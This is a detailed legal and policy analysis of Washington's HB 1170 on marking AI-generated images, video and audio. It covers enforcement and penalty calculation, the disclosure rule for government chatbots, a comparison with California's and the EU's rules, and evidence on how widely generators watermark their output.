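Consumer Reports wanted a stricter bill. *CR submits testimony on Washington's AI content identification bill, HB 1170* lists four requests, made when the bill still required labels that were "extraordinarily difficult to remove": protect consumers' personal data, clarify what the visible and hidden notices must contain, close the licensing loophole and narrow the exempt product categories. The Senate instead deleted both the notices and the licensing duty. The House had already dropped television, streaming and films from the exemptions before passing the bill. Companies gained a right to leave out personal data, but users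 cannot require them to do so.

According to KIRO 7's *Washington governor signs two AI safety bills into law*, HB 1170 was one of the Transparency Coalition's high-priority measures, and the group provided policy and technical expertise as the bill moved through both chambers.

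## Enforcement, penalties and the separate rule for government chatbots

Under HB 1170, only the state attorney general can sue a company for failing to mark its output. The act relies on the per-violation penalties in the Consumer Protection Act, Washington's general law against unfair and deceptive business practices, and sets no fines of its own.

### How a missing mark becomes an unfair practice

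In an ordinary case under the Consumer Protection Act, the attorney general must prove that a company committed an unfair or deceptive act in trade or commerce and that the act affected the public interest. The state must show that the act could have deceived "a substantial portion of the public", but it doesn't have to show that anybody was fooled, according to the Washington Court of Appeals' *State of Washington v. LA Investors, LLC* (2018).

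Many unmarked files would fail that test because, like an obvious cartoon, they deceive nobody. HB 1170 avoids this problem by declaring that any violation of its marking rules "is an unfair or deceptive act in trade or commerce" and a matter of public interest. The attorney general then has to prove only that a covered provider broke the rules. That would probably include proving that marking was reasonable, because the duty itself includes a reasonableness standard.

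The connection to the Consumer Protection Act also gives the attorney general investigative powers. The Washington State Legislature's index to the act, *Chapter 19.86 RCW*, lists demands for documents, written answers and oral testimony. These powers are important here because only the company knows how many monthly users it has and how often its marking software fails.

A court can also order a company to stop a practice and return money it obtained unlawfully. Refunds are unlikely to matter much under HB 1170. For example, a parent who believes a fake video of a school principal has paid nothing to the company whose system made it, and the person who did pay got the video they wanted.

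### Private lawsuits and waivers

Neither individuals nor competitors can sue under the Consumer Protection Act for a breach of HB 1170, so a company that spends money on marking has no claim against a rival that doesn't. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a breach may go unaddressed if the office has other priorities.

Summit Law Group correctly says that the act provides no private right of action. However, the enacted wording rules out only private actions under the Consumer Protection Act "pursuant to this section". A draft by the Washington Senate's environment, energy and technology committee would have ruled out any private right of action "for violations of this chapter".

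Someone who lost money to an AI-made fake could therefore still try an ordinary consumer protection claim against the generator's maker, but it would be hard to win. The automatic rule applies only to the attorney general's actions, so the person would have to prove that the company's own conduct was deceptive and caused the loss.

The act also makes any waiver of its provisions "void and unenforceable", so a company can't avoid the marking duty by putting a consent clause in its terms of service or by having consumers agree to a premium plan without marks. The act does not apply to business-to-business uses.

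### What changed between versions

The enforcement rules changed more often than almost any other part of the bill.

| Version | Who could sue | Guaranteed time to fix a violation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bill, January 2025 | Attorney general and private parties | None | Consumer Protection Act penalties |
| First substitute, January 2025 | Attorney general and, apparently, private parties | 45 days in some cases | Consumer Protection Act penalties |
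| House version, February 2026 | Attorney general | None | Consumer Protection Act penalties |
| Senate environment committee, February 2026 | Attorney general | None | Up to $100,000 for violating an injunction |
| Enacted law | Attorney general | None | Consumer Protection Act penalties |

The original bill made every violation a breach of the Consumer Protection Act without limiting who could sue. That act lets private plaintiffs seek up to triple damages in some cases. At the first House hearing, opponents predicted more litigation and objected that the bill described no specific harm, according to the Legislature's report. The worry about litigation was reasonable, since lawyers could have searched for missing marks on a very large scale. But private suits would also have given the law more than one enforcer.

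The House technology committee responded in January 2025 by giving companies time to fix some violations. If the attorney general decided that a company could cure a violation, the office had to send a notice and wait 45 days before suing. The staff summary mentions no similar wait for private plaintiffs, who were the opponents' main concern.

A year later the committee did nearly the opposite, limiting consumer protection suits to the attorney general and dropping the 45-day repair period. According to the Washington State Legislature's report, Amy Harris of the Washington Technology Industry Association told the House Appropriations Committee that the earlier enforcement mechanism was preferable. The industry had opposed private suits, so she was probably referring to the repair period. Representative Penner tried to restore it in a floor amendment, printed by the Washington State Legislature,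 but the House rejected the amendment on 13 February 2026.

A company can start marking new pictures within a 45-day repair period, but it can't recall the unmarked ones that people have already shared. Companies lost the right to insist on a warning, though the attorney general may still choose to send one first. The Consumer Protection Act also provides for an "assurance of discontinuance", a court-approved promise to stop a practice. Making this promise doesn't count as an admission.

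### Where the $100,000 figure came from

The environment committee's draft removed the Consumer Protection Act from the bill and added a penalty of up to $100,000 per covered provider. The penalty applied only to a company that violated "the terms of any injunction", so a company that failed to mark its files would have owed nothing unless it then disobeyed a court order to comply. Staff described it more broadly, as the penalty for a violation.

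Three days after that committee voted, Nick Fielden of the attorney general's office told the Senate Ways and Means Committee that enforcement would cost the office more unless senators restored its investigative tools and its ability to recover costs. The Legislature's report lists Fielden as taking no side on the bill. The bill's supporters at the hearing, including two industry groups, also backed more investigative tools. Ways and Means then restored enforcement under the Consumer Protection Act and removed the $100,000 penalty.

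The figure still appears in staff summaries, including the Senate's report on the bill as it passed. The Association of Washington Cities' *Action needed* (2026) also repeats it, in a passage written when the environment committee's draft was current. A company's lawyers could cite the Senate report as evidence of a cap, but they would be unlikely to succeed, because the enacted text contains no such limit and staff reports aren't statements of legislative intent. The Washington State Legislature's House report on the final bill describes enforcement without mentioning a cap.

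### The size of the penalty

*RCW 19.86.140*, the penalty section of Washington's Consumer Protection Act as amended in 2024, sets a maximum penalty of $7,500 for each unfair or deceptive act. The penalty for violating an injunction can reach $125,000. An additional $5,000 applies to unlawful acts that target or affect people because of characteristics such as age, race or disability. A general failure to mark files probably wouldn't trigger the extra $5,000, because it affects everyone in the same way.

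The maximum penalty was $2,000 until 2021. Bob Ferguson, who later signed HB 1170 as governor, was then attorney general, and his office requested the bill that raised it. The increase was the first since 1970, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. The maximum could rise again, because the attorney general must review the penalties every five years. The next review is due by December 2027, ten months after HB 1170 takes effect.

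At $7,500 each, 14 violations total more than the $100,000 figure that senators deleted, and a thousand total $7.5 million. A popular image generator can produce a thousand pictures in a few seconds, so the size of a penalty depends heavily on what counts as one violation.

The state also has no deadline for claiming these penalties, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report* on the 2021 increase. A company would be wise to keep records of why it chose its marking method, since it might have to defend that choice many years later, when better methods are common.

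### Files, users or systems

HB 1170 doesn't define what counts as a single violation. Washington courts have addressed this question in other consumer protection cases, two of which are useful here.

LA Investors sent official-looking letters to people who had recently bought or refinanced a home, offering a copy of their property deed for $89. It sent 256,998 of these letters to Washington consumers between 2012 and 2016, and 9,695 people paid. The trial court counted every letter as a violation, including those that recipients threw away, and imposed a $10 penalty for each, a total of $2,569,980. The Washington Court of Appeals upheld this because each deceptive act is a separate violation, whether or not it deceives anyone.

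The second case concerned Comcast, a cable company that had signed customers up for a repair plan without their consent. The trial court counted 20,049 customers. On appeal, the Washington Court of Appeals' *State of Washington v. Comcast Cable Communications Management, LLC* held that it should have counted the 30,946 accounts, because Comcast had needed consent for each account. The trial court had also treated each of 12 monthly charges as a violation, at $25 apiece, so the change made a large difference:

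- by customer: 20,049 × 12 × $25 = $6,014,700
- by account: 30,946 × 12 × $25 = $9,283,800

The Comcast decision suggests counting violations by how many times the company failed to do what the law required. HB 1170 requires provenance data "in any video, image, or audio content" that the system creates or materially alters. This duty applies to each piece of content, so each file without the data would most likely count as one violation.

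Suppose a software fault switches off marking for a day, during which 20,000 people in Washington make 100,000 pictures. The table uses both the $10 from the LA Investors case and the maximum.

| Unit | Violations | At $10 each | At $7,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 1 | $10 | $7,500 |
| User | 20,000 | $200,000 | $150 million |
| File | 100,000 | $1 million | $750 million |

Counting by user has little support in the text, because the company doesn't owe each customer a separate duty. Counting by system is more plausible, because the company could argue that it committed one act, a faulty software update, and that the pictures were merely the result. But LA Investors could have made the same argument, since it designed one misleading letter and then printed many copies.

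The argument for a single violation is stronger under the rule on removal and tampering, which requires a company to use reasonable "methods". A company that chooses a weak method for its whole system has arguably broken that rule once. The attorney general could reply that the company broke it again each time it used the method on a file.

A court might also count only files connected to Washington, even though the marking duty has no stated geographic limit. Both earlier cases counted only Washington consumers or accounts, and HB 1170 lets the attorney general sue on behalf of "persons residing in the state". Counting only those files would greatly reduce the total for a service with users worldwide.

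The state wouldn't have to examine every file. In the Comcast case, the state's expert analysed recorded sales calls covering 1,830 accounts and found that roughly a third of the customers hadn't consented. The court applied the sample's rates to 86,080 accounts. An investigator could similarly generate a few thousand pictures, check how many lack readable provenance data, and apply that rate to the company's production figures. This would work well for a steady fault but be less reliable for an intermittent one, because the sample would have to come from dates when the fault was occurring.

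### How a judge would set the amount

A court that finds a violation must impose a penalty, but the Washington Court of Appeals confirmed that the trial judge decides the amount. The $10 for each letter was 0.5% of the maximum at the time. A $750 million penalty for a one-day fault is unlikely, and a company facing one would also argue that it violates the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

Judges in Washington may consider five factors from a federal case about mass mailings by Reader's Digest, although they don't have to:

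- whether the company acted in good faith
- the harm to the public
- the company's ability to pay
- the need to remove any profit from the violation
- the need to uphold the authority of the enforcement agency

For a large AI company, good faith would probably matter most. The judge in the LA Investors case stressed that the company had kept sending letters after the state put it on notice in 2013. A warning from the attorney general would therefore matter under HB 1170, even though the law doesn't require one. A provider that fixed a fault within hours might owe nothing, since it could argue it had done everything reasonable and so hadn't broken the law.

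Profit is harder to assess. Marking costs little per file, so a company saves little by leaving the mark out. It might gain more from customers who prefer unmarked pictures, but the state would struggle to prove how many chose the company for that reason.

### What enforcement would cost the state

At the House Appropriations hearing on 26 January 2026, staff estimated that the bill would cost the state between $66,000 and $311,000 in fiscal year 2028 and between $130,000 and $623,000 the following year, according to Citizen Portal's AI-written summary. The top figure matched an earlier estimate of the cost of intensive enforcement if many companies failed to comply. The first year's costs are about half the second's, most likely because that version of the bill would have taken effect in January 2028, halfway through the state's fiscal year.

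These are only rough guides to the cost of the enacted law, which covers different companies, has fewer duties to check and starts 11 months earlier. The official fiscal notes are a better source for exact figures. BillTrack50's *WA HB1170*, a bill-tracking page, lists separate notes for the original bill and both House substitutes, and a partial one for the Ways and Means text.

Even the top estimate is modest for litigation against some of the world's richest companies. The state sued Comcast in 2016, had a six-week trial and was still arguing about the penalties on appeal in 2021. One contested case of that kind could take up most of the HB 1170 budget for several years. The state can ask a court to make the company pay its legal costs, but only after it wins. The attorney general will probably rely on warnings and settlements where possible.

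HB 1170 doesn't require the attorney general to issue rules or guidance, so companies can't count on having an official explanation of "reasonable" before February 2027. The attorney general's office ran the state's AI Task Force, which published its final report on 1 July 2026. According to *Brewer Public Affairs Interim Update*, a lobbyist's newsletter, the report makes 11 policy recommendations. Four matched bills that had already passed, four matched bills that had stalled, and three had no bill yet. These are proposals for legislators, and the newsletter mentions no instructions for companies on complying with HB 1170.

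### The notice on government chatbots

Section 6 of the act applies to any government agency that offers an AI system "intended to interact with consumers", such as a chatbot that answers parking permit questions on a city's website. The agency must tell each person, before or at the time of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI system.

Agencies must provide the notice even if it "would be obvious to a reasonable consumer" that they are using an AI chatbot. For example, a chatbot with a robot's name and picture would still need one. This means agencies don't have to guess what consumers will find obvious, and a notice costs almost nothing to add.

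The notice must be clear, conspicuously posted and in plain language. It can't use a "dark pattern", which the Association of Washington Cities describes as an interface that misleads people into actions they are unaware of. An agency may use a link to a separate web page, but this is hard to reconcile with the requirement to be conspicuous, because few people would follow a small link labelled "About this service". It is safer to put the notice beside the chat box and use the link for details. The rule's wording also suits screens better than telephones. An agency with an automated voice line would presumably have to play a short message at the start of the call.

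Under the enacted text, the duty applies only when an AI system itself interacts with people. It doesn't apply when a city employee uses AI to draft an email to a resident and then sends it, because the resident is dealing with the employee. The cities' association describes the rule more broadly, as covering governments that "use AI systems in interactions with customers". Unlike the marking duty, the rule has no minimum number of users, so it applies to even the smallest town with a chatbot.

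### A definition that doesn't exist

Section 6 gives "artificial intelligence system" the same meaning as in section 1, but section 1 of the final text defines only "artificial intelligence", as the use of machine learning and related technologies to let computers perform tasks "normally associated with human intelligence or perception". The 2025 substitute did define an AI system, but the House committee changed the definition the following January, before senators wrote section 6.

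A court would probably read the undefined term to mean a system that uses artificial intelligence as the law defines it. On that reading, a chatbot that follows a fixed menu of questions and answers needs no notice, because it was not trained on data. A telephone line that uses machine learning to recognise callers' speech probably does need one, even if a person wrote every answer, because the definition specifically mentions speech processing.

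The act doesn't define "consumer" either. The word fits someone asking about a library card reasonably well, but it is a less natural fit for someone applying for unemployment benefits or disputing a fine. Those people have at least as much reason to want to know whether they are talking to a machine, so agencies would be sensible to give everyone the notice.

### The cities' objection and the missing penalty

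The Association of Washington Cities took no part in the debate on HB 1170 until the environment committee added the chatbot rule in February 2026. On 6 March, two days after the Senate passed the bill, the association called the Senate's version an "unfunded mandate" and urged its members to ask their representatives to reject it. The House accepted that version five days later.

The bill gave cities new work without funding, as the association said, but the objection is less persuasive because the work is inexpensive. Most cities need only add a sentence to a web page. Finding every tool that qualifies is a larger task, especially where a software supplier has added an AI assistant to a product the city already used. Cities have until 1 February 2027 to do this.

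The act probably has no penalty for a city that misses the deadline. It places the chatbot rule, section 6, in Title 42 of the state code, separate from the marking rules in Title 19. The attorney general can sue under HB 1170 only for violations of "this chapter", which is the one in Title 19, so neither the $7,500 penalty nor the rule that automatically treats violations as unfair practices applies to section 6. The exemptions are also limited to the Title 19 chapter, so a city can't avoid the notice by calling its chatbot an "interactive experience".

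The separation was probably deliberate. The environment committee's draft also had it, and the $100,000 penalty in that draft applied only to covered providers. The attorney general also represents state agencies, which would make suing them awkward. A resident might be able to ask a court to order an agency to post the notice, but few people would pay for a lawsuit over a missing notice. Compliance will depend mostly on agencies' own lawyers and on complaints from the public.

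## How the law compares with California's and the European Union's rules

HB 1170 was originally very similar to California's AI Transparency Act. The bill that Representative Shavers filed in January 2025 defined a covered provider in nearly the same words, including the threshold of one million monthly "visitors or users". Since then, Washington has dropped most of the duties it took from California's act, while California has extended its act to much smaller companies. The European Union (EU) has its own marking rule, which also covers text. From February 2027, a company with a popular image generator will usually have to comply with all three.

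### California's first two laws

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), enacted in 2024 as Senate Bill 942 (SB 942), set a start date of 1 January 2026. It required large providers to offer a free detection tool and an optional visible label, and to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems created. Providers also had to require licensees to preserve a system's ability to add that disclosure.

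A year later Assembly Bill 853 (AB 853), the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), postponed the start to 2 August 2026. It also created duties for businesses that may not make AI generators at all:

- From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must detect provenance data in the content they distribute and let users inspect it.
- From the same date, sites that offer generative AI systems for download may not distribute systems that break the act's rules.
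- From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must offer users a hidden disclosure in what they record, switched on by default.

The dates come from TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. The duties appear in *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, and on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy.

A "large online platform" is a social network, file-sharing service, search engine or mass messaging service that had more than two million monthly users in the past year. A messaging service counts only if it lets people send something to more than 100 users at once.

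The definition in California's statute covers anyone who produces a device "for sale in the state", so the camera rule applies even to a phone made in Vietnam if it is produced for sale in California. *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026) described the rule as applying to devices manufactured in California.

*SB 1000* (2026), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes California's approach as three steps: label all AI content "fake", label much real content "real", and display the labels prominently online. HB 1170 covers only the first step and applies only to large providers.

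### What SB 1000 changed

California's act had not yet taken effect when Washington senators rewrote HB 1170 in February 2026, so opponents had reason to call California's rules unsettled. Two months after the act took effect, California rewrote it through Senate Bill 1000 (SB 1000), which became law on 30 September 2026 with immediate effect.

Senator Josh Becker wrote both this bill and SB 942. He told the Assembly committee that one of his two main reasons for the rewrite was that visible labels lead people to assume unlabeled content is authentic, when it may not be. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to hidden marks once platforms start displaying them.

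The other reason was a possible mismatch between the two earlier laws. AB 853 required platforms to read provenance data only if it met widely adopted standards. Becker argued that SB 942 didn't require providers' marks to meet those standards, so a mark could satisfy SB 942 even if no platform had to read it. SB 1000 now requires hidden disclosures to follow, or work with, "widely recognized industry standards".

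In August 2026, Morgan Lewis warned in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* that SB 1000 could "vastly expand" the act. The bill did expand it, mostly by deleting the threshold of one million users. The enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, defines a covered provider as anyone who makes a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. A student whose image generator has 40 users now has the same basic duties as Google. The law took effect immediately, so newly covered small providers had no time to prepare, which seems harsh.

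Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) compares California's old and new duties. Providers no longer have to offer a visible label. A "disclosure verification tool" replaces the detection tool, a more accurate name because the tool detects a provider's marks instead of relying on how the content looks. It must be free and open to the public, accept an uploaded file or a link, and work through other software. A provider may send users to another party's tool if it meets the same conditions and can read the provider's marks. This helps the student, who can link to an existing checker instead of building one.

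The hidden disclosure must now appear in altered content as well as new content, unless the change is a "minor modification". It must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the file. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". These requirements apply only "to the extent it is technically feasible", with no reference to commercial reasons like the one in Washington's standard.

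SB 1000 also replaced the rules for companies that license a generator from its developer. If a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it breaks the act, the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report back. If it does neither, the developer must tell the attorney general. Developers don't have to monitor their licensees.

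This rule is gentler than the licence rule that Washington's senators deleted, because it allows time for repairs. Washington might therefore have been able to keep a workable rule for licensed models instead of having none.

The Assembly committee's June analysis lists no opposition to SB 1000. TechNet, which had testified against HB 1170 in 2025, took a "support if amended" position on SB 1000, even though the bill kept a free checking tool. This doesn't quite amount to a change of view, because rejecting SB 1000 would have left California's older, clumsier tool requirement in force, while rejecting HB 1170 would have left Washington with no requirement.

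### The EU's duties for AI companies and publishers

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets separate duties for companies that make AI systems and those that use them professionally. Makers, which the act calls providers, must ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable" as artificial. Their marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the article's wording from the official consolidated text.

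The EU rules set no minimum number of users. They cover a provider outside Europe if people use its system's output in the EU, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains. They don't require a mark on source code, and they exempt some business and industrial uses. The Commission calls the exemption for those uses narrow and attaches conditions to it, while Washington's business-to-business exclusion has none.

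The EU rules also impose duties on professional users, or "deployers", which have no equivalent in HB 1170 or California's act. A deployer that uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. A deepfake is an image, audio recording or video that resembles a real person, object, place or event and would falsely appear authentic. People must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special software, so the provider's hidden mark isn't enough. For obvious satire, fiction or art, the disclosure may be discreet enough not to spoil the work. Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has been through human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

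Under the EU's AI Act, an advertising agency that puts a fake mayor in a realistic commercial would have to label it. Someone who fakes a video of a school principal would not, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. The visible-label requirement therefore applies to advertisers and media companies but exempts many of the people who make fakes out of malice.

Article 50 also requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Washington's notice requirement applies even when this is obvious, but only to government agencies.

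Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. That deadline has passed, so older systems must now mark their output too. The extension did not delay the deepfake rule.

National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the European Commission's AI Office takes over when the same company, or a company in the same group, makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. The best-known chatbots are made this way, so the AI Office will probably handle many of the most important cases.

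### The European code of practice

Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) to turn Article 50's general wording into engineering tasks. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the Commission's web page of the same title.

Providers that sign the code must mark images, video and audio with at least two layers, digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because the code treats any single method as inadequate in most cases. They may add a fingerprint log, but it can't replace either layer. If someone uploads a file that already has provenance metadata, the provider must try to preserve that metadata. Providers must also forbid users to remove marks deliberately, although the code acknowledges that nobody can guarantee compliance.

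Signatories must provide a free way to check for their marks, and must open it to the general public if the public may see the content. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users of a costly service, but never journalists, fact-checkers or researchers. If a company retires its checker, the replacement must still recognise older files. HB 1170 has no such rule, so a Washington provider could switch to a new watermark and leave people with no way to read the old one.

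The code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata. It likewise encourages providers to offer an optional visible label, which California has just stopped requiring.

HB 1170 requires much less than the European code and gives companies that comply more legal protection. A company that uses the C2PA specification is "considered compliant" with Washington's rule on removal, even without a watermark. The European code requires both metadata and a watermark, but it states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The 2026 amending regulation adds that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission has judged the code adequate and promises signatories legal certainty, which slightly overstates the protection they get under that wording. Signing still has a practical benefit, because a company that chooses other methods has to prove that they work.

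### The three sets of rules side by side

| | Washington | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Makers of generators with over 1 million monthly users, open to Washington consumers for personal use | Makers of any generator that is publicly accessible in California | Makers of generators on the EU market or whose output people use there, and professional users who make deepfakes |
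| Media | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio, text |
| Hidden mark | Required if commercially and technically reasonable, with no prescribed details | Required if technically feasible, with prescribed details | Required, and the code calls for signed metadata plus a watermark |
| Visible label | None | None since 30 September 2026 | Required for deepfakes by professional users |
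| Checking tool | None | Free public tool | Output must be detectable, and the code calls for a free tool |
| Platform duties | None | Detect provenance data and let users inspect it, from 1 January 2027 | None in Article 50, though the code encourages platforms to keep metadata |
| Penalty | Up to $7,500 per violation | $5,000 per violation, with each day a separate violation | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
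| Start date | 1 February 2027 | 2 August 2026, rewritten on 30 September 2026 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems |

The penalties are hard to compare because they can be calculated in different ways. Suppose a company's marking fails for 30 days and its system produces 100,000 unmarked pictures a day. If each day counts as one violation in California, the company owes 30 × $5,000 = $150,000. A Washington court that counted every picture and chose $10 for each would impose a penalty of $30 million. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

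Total penalties could be higher in California, because its act doesn't clearly limit a company to one violation a day and failing to provide a checking tool would be a separate violation. A company is also more likely to face a case there, because city attorneys and county counsel can sue as well as the attorney general.

### Does complying in California satisfy Washington?

HB 1170 has no clause that accepts compliance with another state's law, so a company whose image generator meets every California rule must still check each of HB 1170's requirements.

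The company's files contain or link to the provider's name, the system's name and a statement that the system created or altered the picture. This information meets Washington's definition of provenance data and lets a user assess whether the picture came from that provider's system. If the company relies on a watermark, people can read it with California's free tool, which removes the doubt about private detectors under the Liias amendment.

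A company that meets California's rule on removal also meets Washington's, because "extraordinarily difficult to remove" is a higher standard than reasonable methods. California also requires marks to follow or work with recognised standards, so many companies will qualify for Washington's shortcut without doing anything more.

HB 1170 doesn't conflict with California's law over personal data. California requires a unique identifier, which a provider might be able to link to a customer, but HB 1170 doesn't forbid such identifiers.

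The one real gap concerns edits. Both states exempt minor modifications, and their lists are so similar that they probably have a common source. California's list is closed and has no condition about meaning, so cropping is always exempt there. In Washington, the exemption covers only changes that don't significantly affect what people perceive or understand. Three edits by an AI system show the difference:

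- Cropping an attacker out of a photograph, so that the victim looks like the aggressor, needs no mark in California but may need one in Washington.
- Turning a grey sky deep orange is a "change to color" in California, even if viewers will think they see a wildfire. Washington may require a mark.
- Enlarging a blurred face and inventing its features is arguably just "scaling" in California. In Washington it may need a mark if the tool is part of a general image generator.

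A company that copied California's list into its software could therefore break Washington's law while complying with California's. The simplest solution is to mark every file the generative system changes and record the kind of change. The European code encourages providers to record this anyway, and a note that AI "cropped" a photograph is much less alarming than a bare statement that AI altered it.

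A company can comply with Washington's law and still fall well short of California's. It could satisfy Washington by attaching a signed record with no date, without adding a watermark or offering a checking tool. California requires both the date and the tool. It also requires the disclosure to be "extraordinarily difficult to remove", and the company would struggle to say that of metadata that a screenshot removes, at least for pictures that it could feasibly watermark.

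California also requires marks on some edits that Washington exempts. Washington's list of minor modifications includes resampling and applying a filter, but California's doesn't. Light skin smoothing probably needs a mark in California but not in Washington.

### Companies bound in only one state

Most of the companies that only one state's law covers fall under California's. They include every provider of an AI generator with a million users or fewer, along with platforms, model-hosting sites and camera makers. They also include online shops with virtual fitting rooms, which Washington exempts as "interactive experiences". California's exemption also covered interactive experiences, television, streaming and films until September, when the state narrowed it to video games without user-generated material.

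California's act has no general exclusion for business-to-business uses, but it covers only publicly accessible systems. It might cover a design tool that any advertising agency can sign up for online, while a bank's internal tool would fall outside it.

Washington alone will cover some assistive technology. California exempts systems "designed to primarily function as assistive technology" until 1 January 2029, and a company that falsely claims the exemption faces a $50,000 penalty per day. For example, if an app with 1.5 million users describes a blind person's surroundings in a synthetic voice, Washington's law would apply to its audio from February 2027, while California's would exempt it until 2029. The company could argue in Washington that marking live speech isn't reasonable.

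A company could also block users in California and so be bound only by Washington's law. Few would give up the largest state's market to do this, because Washington requires the same marks.

### How much consistency HB 1170 creates

Supporters present these laws as one emerging system. Senator Josh Becker told a television station in August that "this is now a global standard really because of my bill" and that Washington had adopted similar legislation, Maxwell reported. His office's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the experts who led work on the European marking rules as saying those rules "are aligned with" California's.

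A company that adds signed metadata and a watermark to every file, includes the details California requires and runs a free public checker will meet nearly all the technical requirements of Washington, California and the European Union. None of the three forbids something that another requires, so companies are not in the "impossible place" that an industry witness in Washington feared.

A company that designs for Europe first could still fall short in Washington. The code lets companies offer a checker only to users in the EU, and it encourages but doesn't require them to name the provider in the metadata. If a company did only the minimum on both points, a viewer in Washington could be left with a generic "AI-generated" tag, which probably isn't enough under HB 1170.

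The claim is weaker for lawyers, and it has become weaker since Becker made it. In August, California and Washington both used a threshold of a million users to determine who must mark content. SB 1000 ended that agreement eight weeks later. It also brought the states closer on which content needs a mark, because California now requires marks on altered files and exempts minor edits, as Washington does.

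HB 1170 contributes only modestly to consistency, because California's act already covers almost every company that Washington's does. Washington mainly adds its own enforcer, which would matter if a company marked files only for users in California or if California weakened its act. Congress could override both states' laws.

Washington's law refers to commonly supported standards without prescribing fields. One advantage of this shorter text is that providers can follow California's future changes without waiting for Washington's legislature to amend it. In 2029, for example, California will require the hidden disclosure to state whether a system is assistive technology, and a provider can add that information without affecting its compliance in Washington.

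People in Washington may benefit more from California's act than from some parts of their own. California's checking tools must be "publicly accessible", and nothing in the act limits them to Californians. The parent in Tacoma who receives a suspicious video could upload it to the generator's tool, much as the House version of HB 1170 was meant to allow. From January, large platforms may find it easier to show provenance data to everyone than to Californians alone. But Washington's attorney general can't enforce either duty. A company that blocked Washington users from its checker would not break HB 1170 if those users could still read its marks some other way.

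## Whether marking helps people recognise AI-made media

HB 1170 will help people recognise AI-made media only if a chain of claims holds:

1. Much of the deceptive media that people see comes from systems the law covers.
2. Those systems mark what they make.
3. The mark is still readable after people share the file.
4. Viewers can check for the mark, and do.
5. Knowing a file's origin improves their judgement of it.

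The evidence is fairly good on how companies mark files and what platforms do with the marks, but limited on where deceptive media comes from and how often people check for marks.

### Where deceptive media comes from

There seems to be no reliable count of how much deceptive media each AI system has produced. It would be hard to produce one, because people usually can't tell from an unmarked fake which system made it. Counting only marked fakes would overstate the share from companies that mark their output.

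The claim is plausible for casual fakes. Someone who wants a fake picture quickly will probably use a popular app from a large company, because these apps are easy to use and give good results. Someone planning a fraud has more reason to look for a generator that leaves no mark, and marking laws strengthen that reason.

A lot of deceptive media involves no AI, so even perfect marking of AI output would do nothing about it. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) note in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that photographs taken out of context or deceptively cropped are still a pressing problem.

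### How many generators mark their output

The most detailed audit, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025), tested 50 widely used image generators. The researchers made at least two pictures with each, one from the request "A PhD student" and one from a request for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump at a McDonald's. They searched the files for metadata and known watermarks, and read the systems' documentation and any available code. Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) marked at least some of their pictures.

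| Kind of system | Tested | Marked some or all pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Companies running their own model | 10 | 8 |
| Apps using another company's model and naming it | 15 | 6 |
| Models and apps hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 10 | 2 |
| Apps using others' models under their own brand | 15 | 3 |

Five of the 19 marked only some pictures. In another 11, the researchers found metadata but no watermark, so a screenshot would have removed the only mark they could detect, though they could have missed secret watermarks. Companies with their own models mostly marked their output, while apps built on somebody else's model mostly didn't.

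The audit predates the European and Californian rules, so it is better evidence of what companies did without a legal duty than of what they do now. *AI Watermarking* (June 2026), an overview of policy and technology, still described marking as limited but growing, and most common for images.

### What the best-known companies do now

Google adds its SynthID watermark to images, video and audio from its own tools. By October 2026, more than 180 billion items from Google and its partners carried the watermark, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Google also attaches C2PA metadata. Indicator, an investigative news site, found in March 2026 that Google was doing this more consistently than in the previous autumn.

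OpenAI uses both methods for images. It began attaching C2PA metadata in 2024 and added SynthID in May 2026, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). It has also put a SynthID watermark in its generated audio since July. Some older models still available to developers are exceptions, and OpenAI tells customers who use its models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service that watermark coverage varies there. OpenAI has discontinued its video generator, Sora.

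Meta has its own watermark, Content Seal, and in summer 2026 it released a public page for detecting it, according to the EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters. In March, Meta AI recorded the origin of images in a standard IPTC metadata field instead of a signed C2PA record. IPTC pointed out that Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

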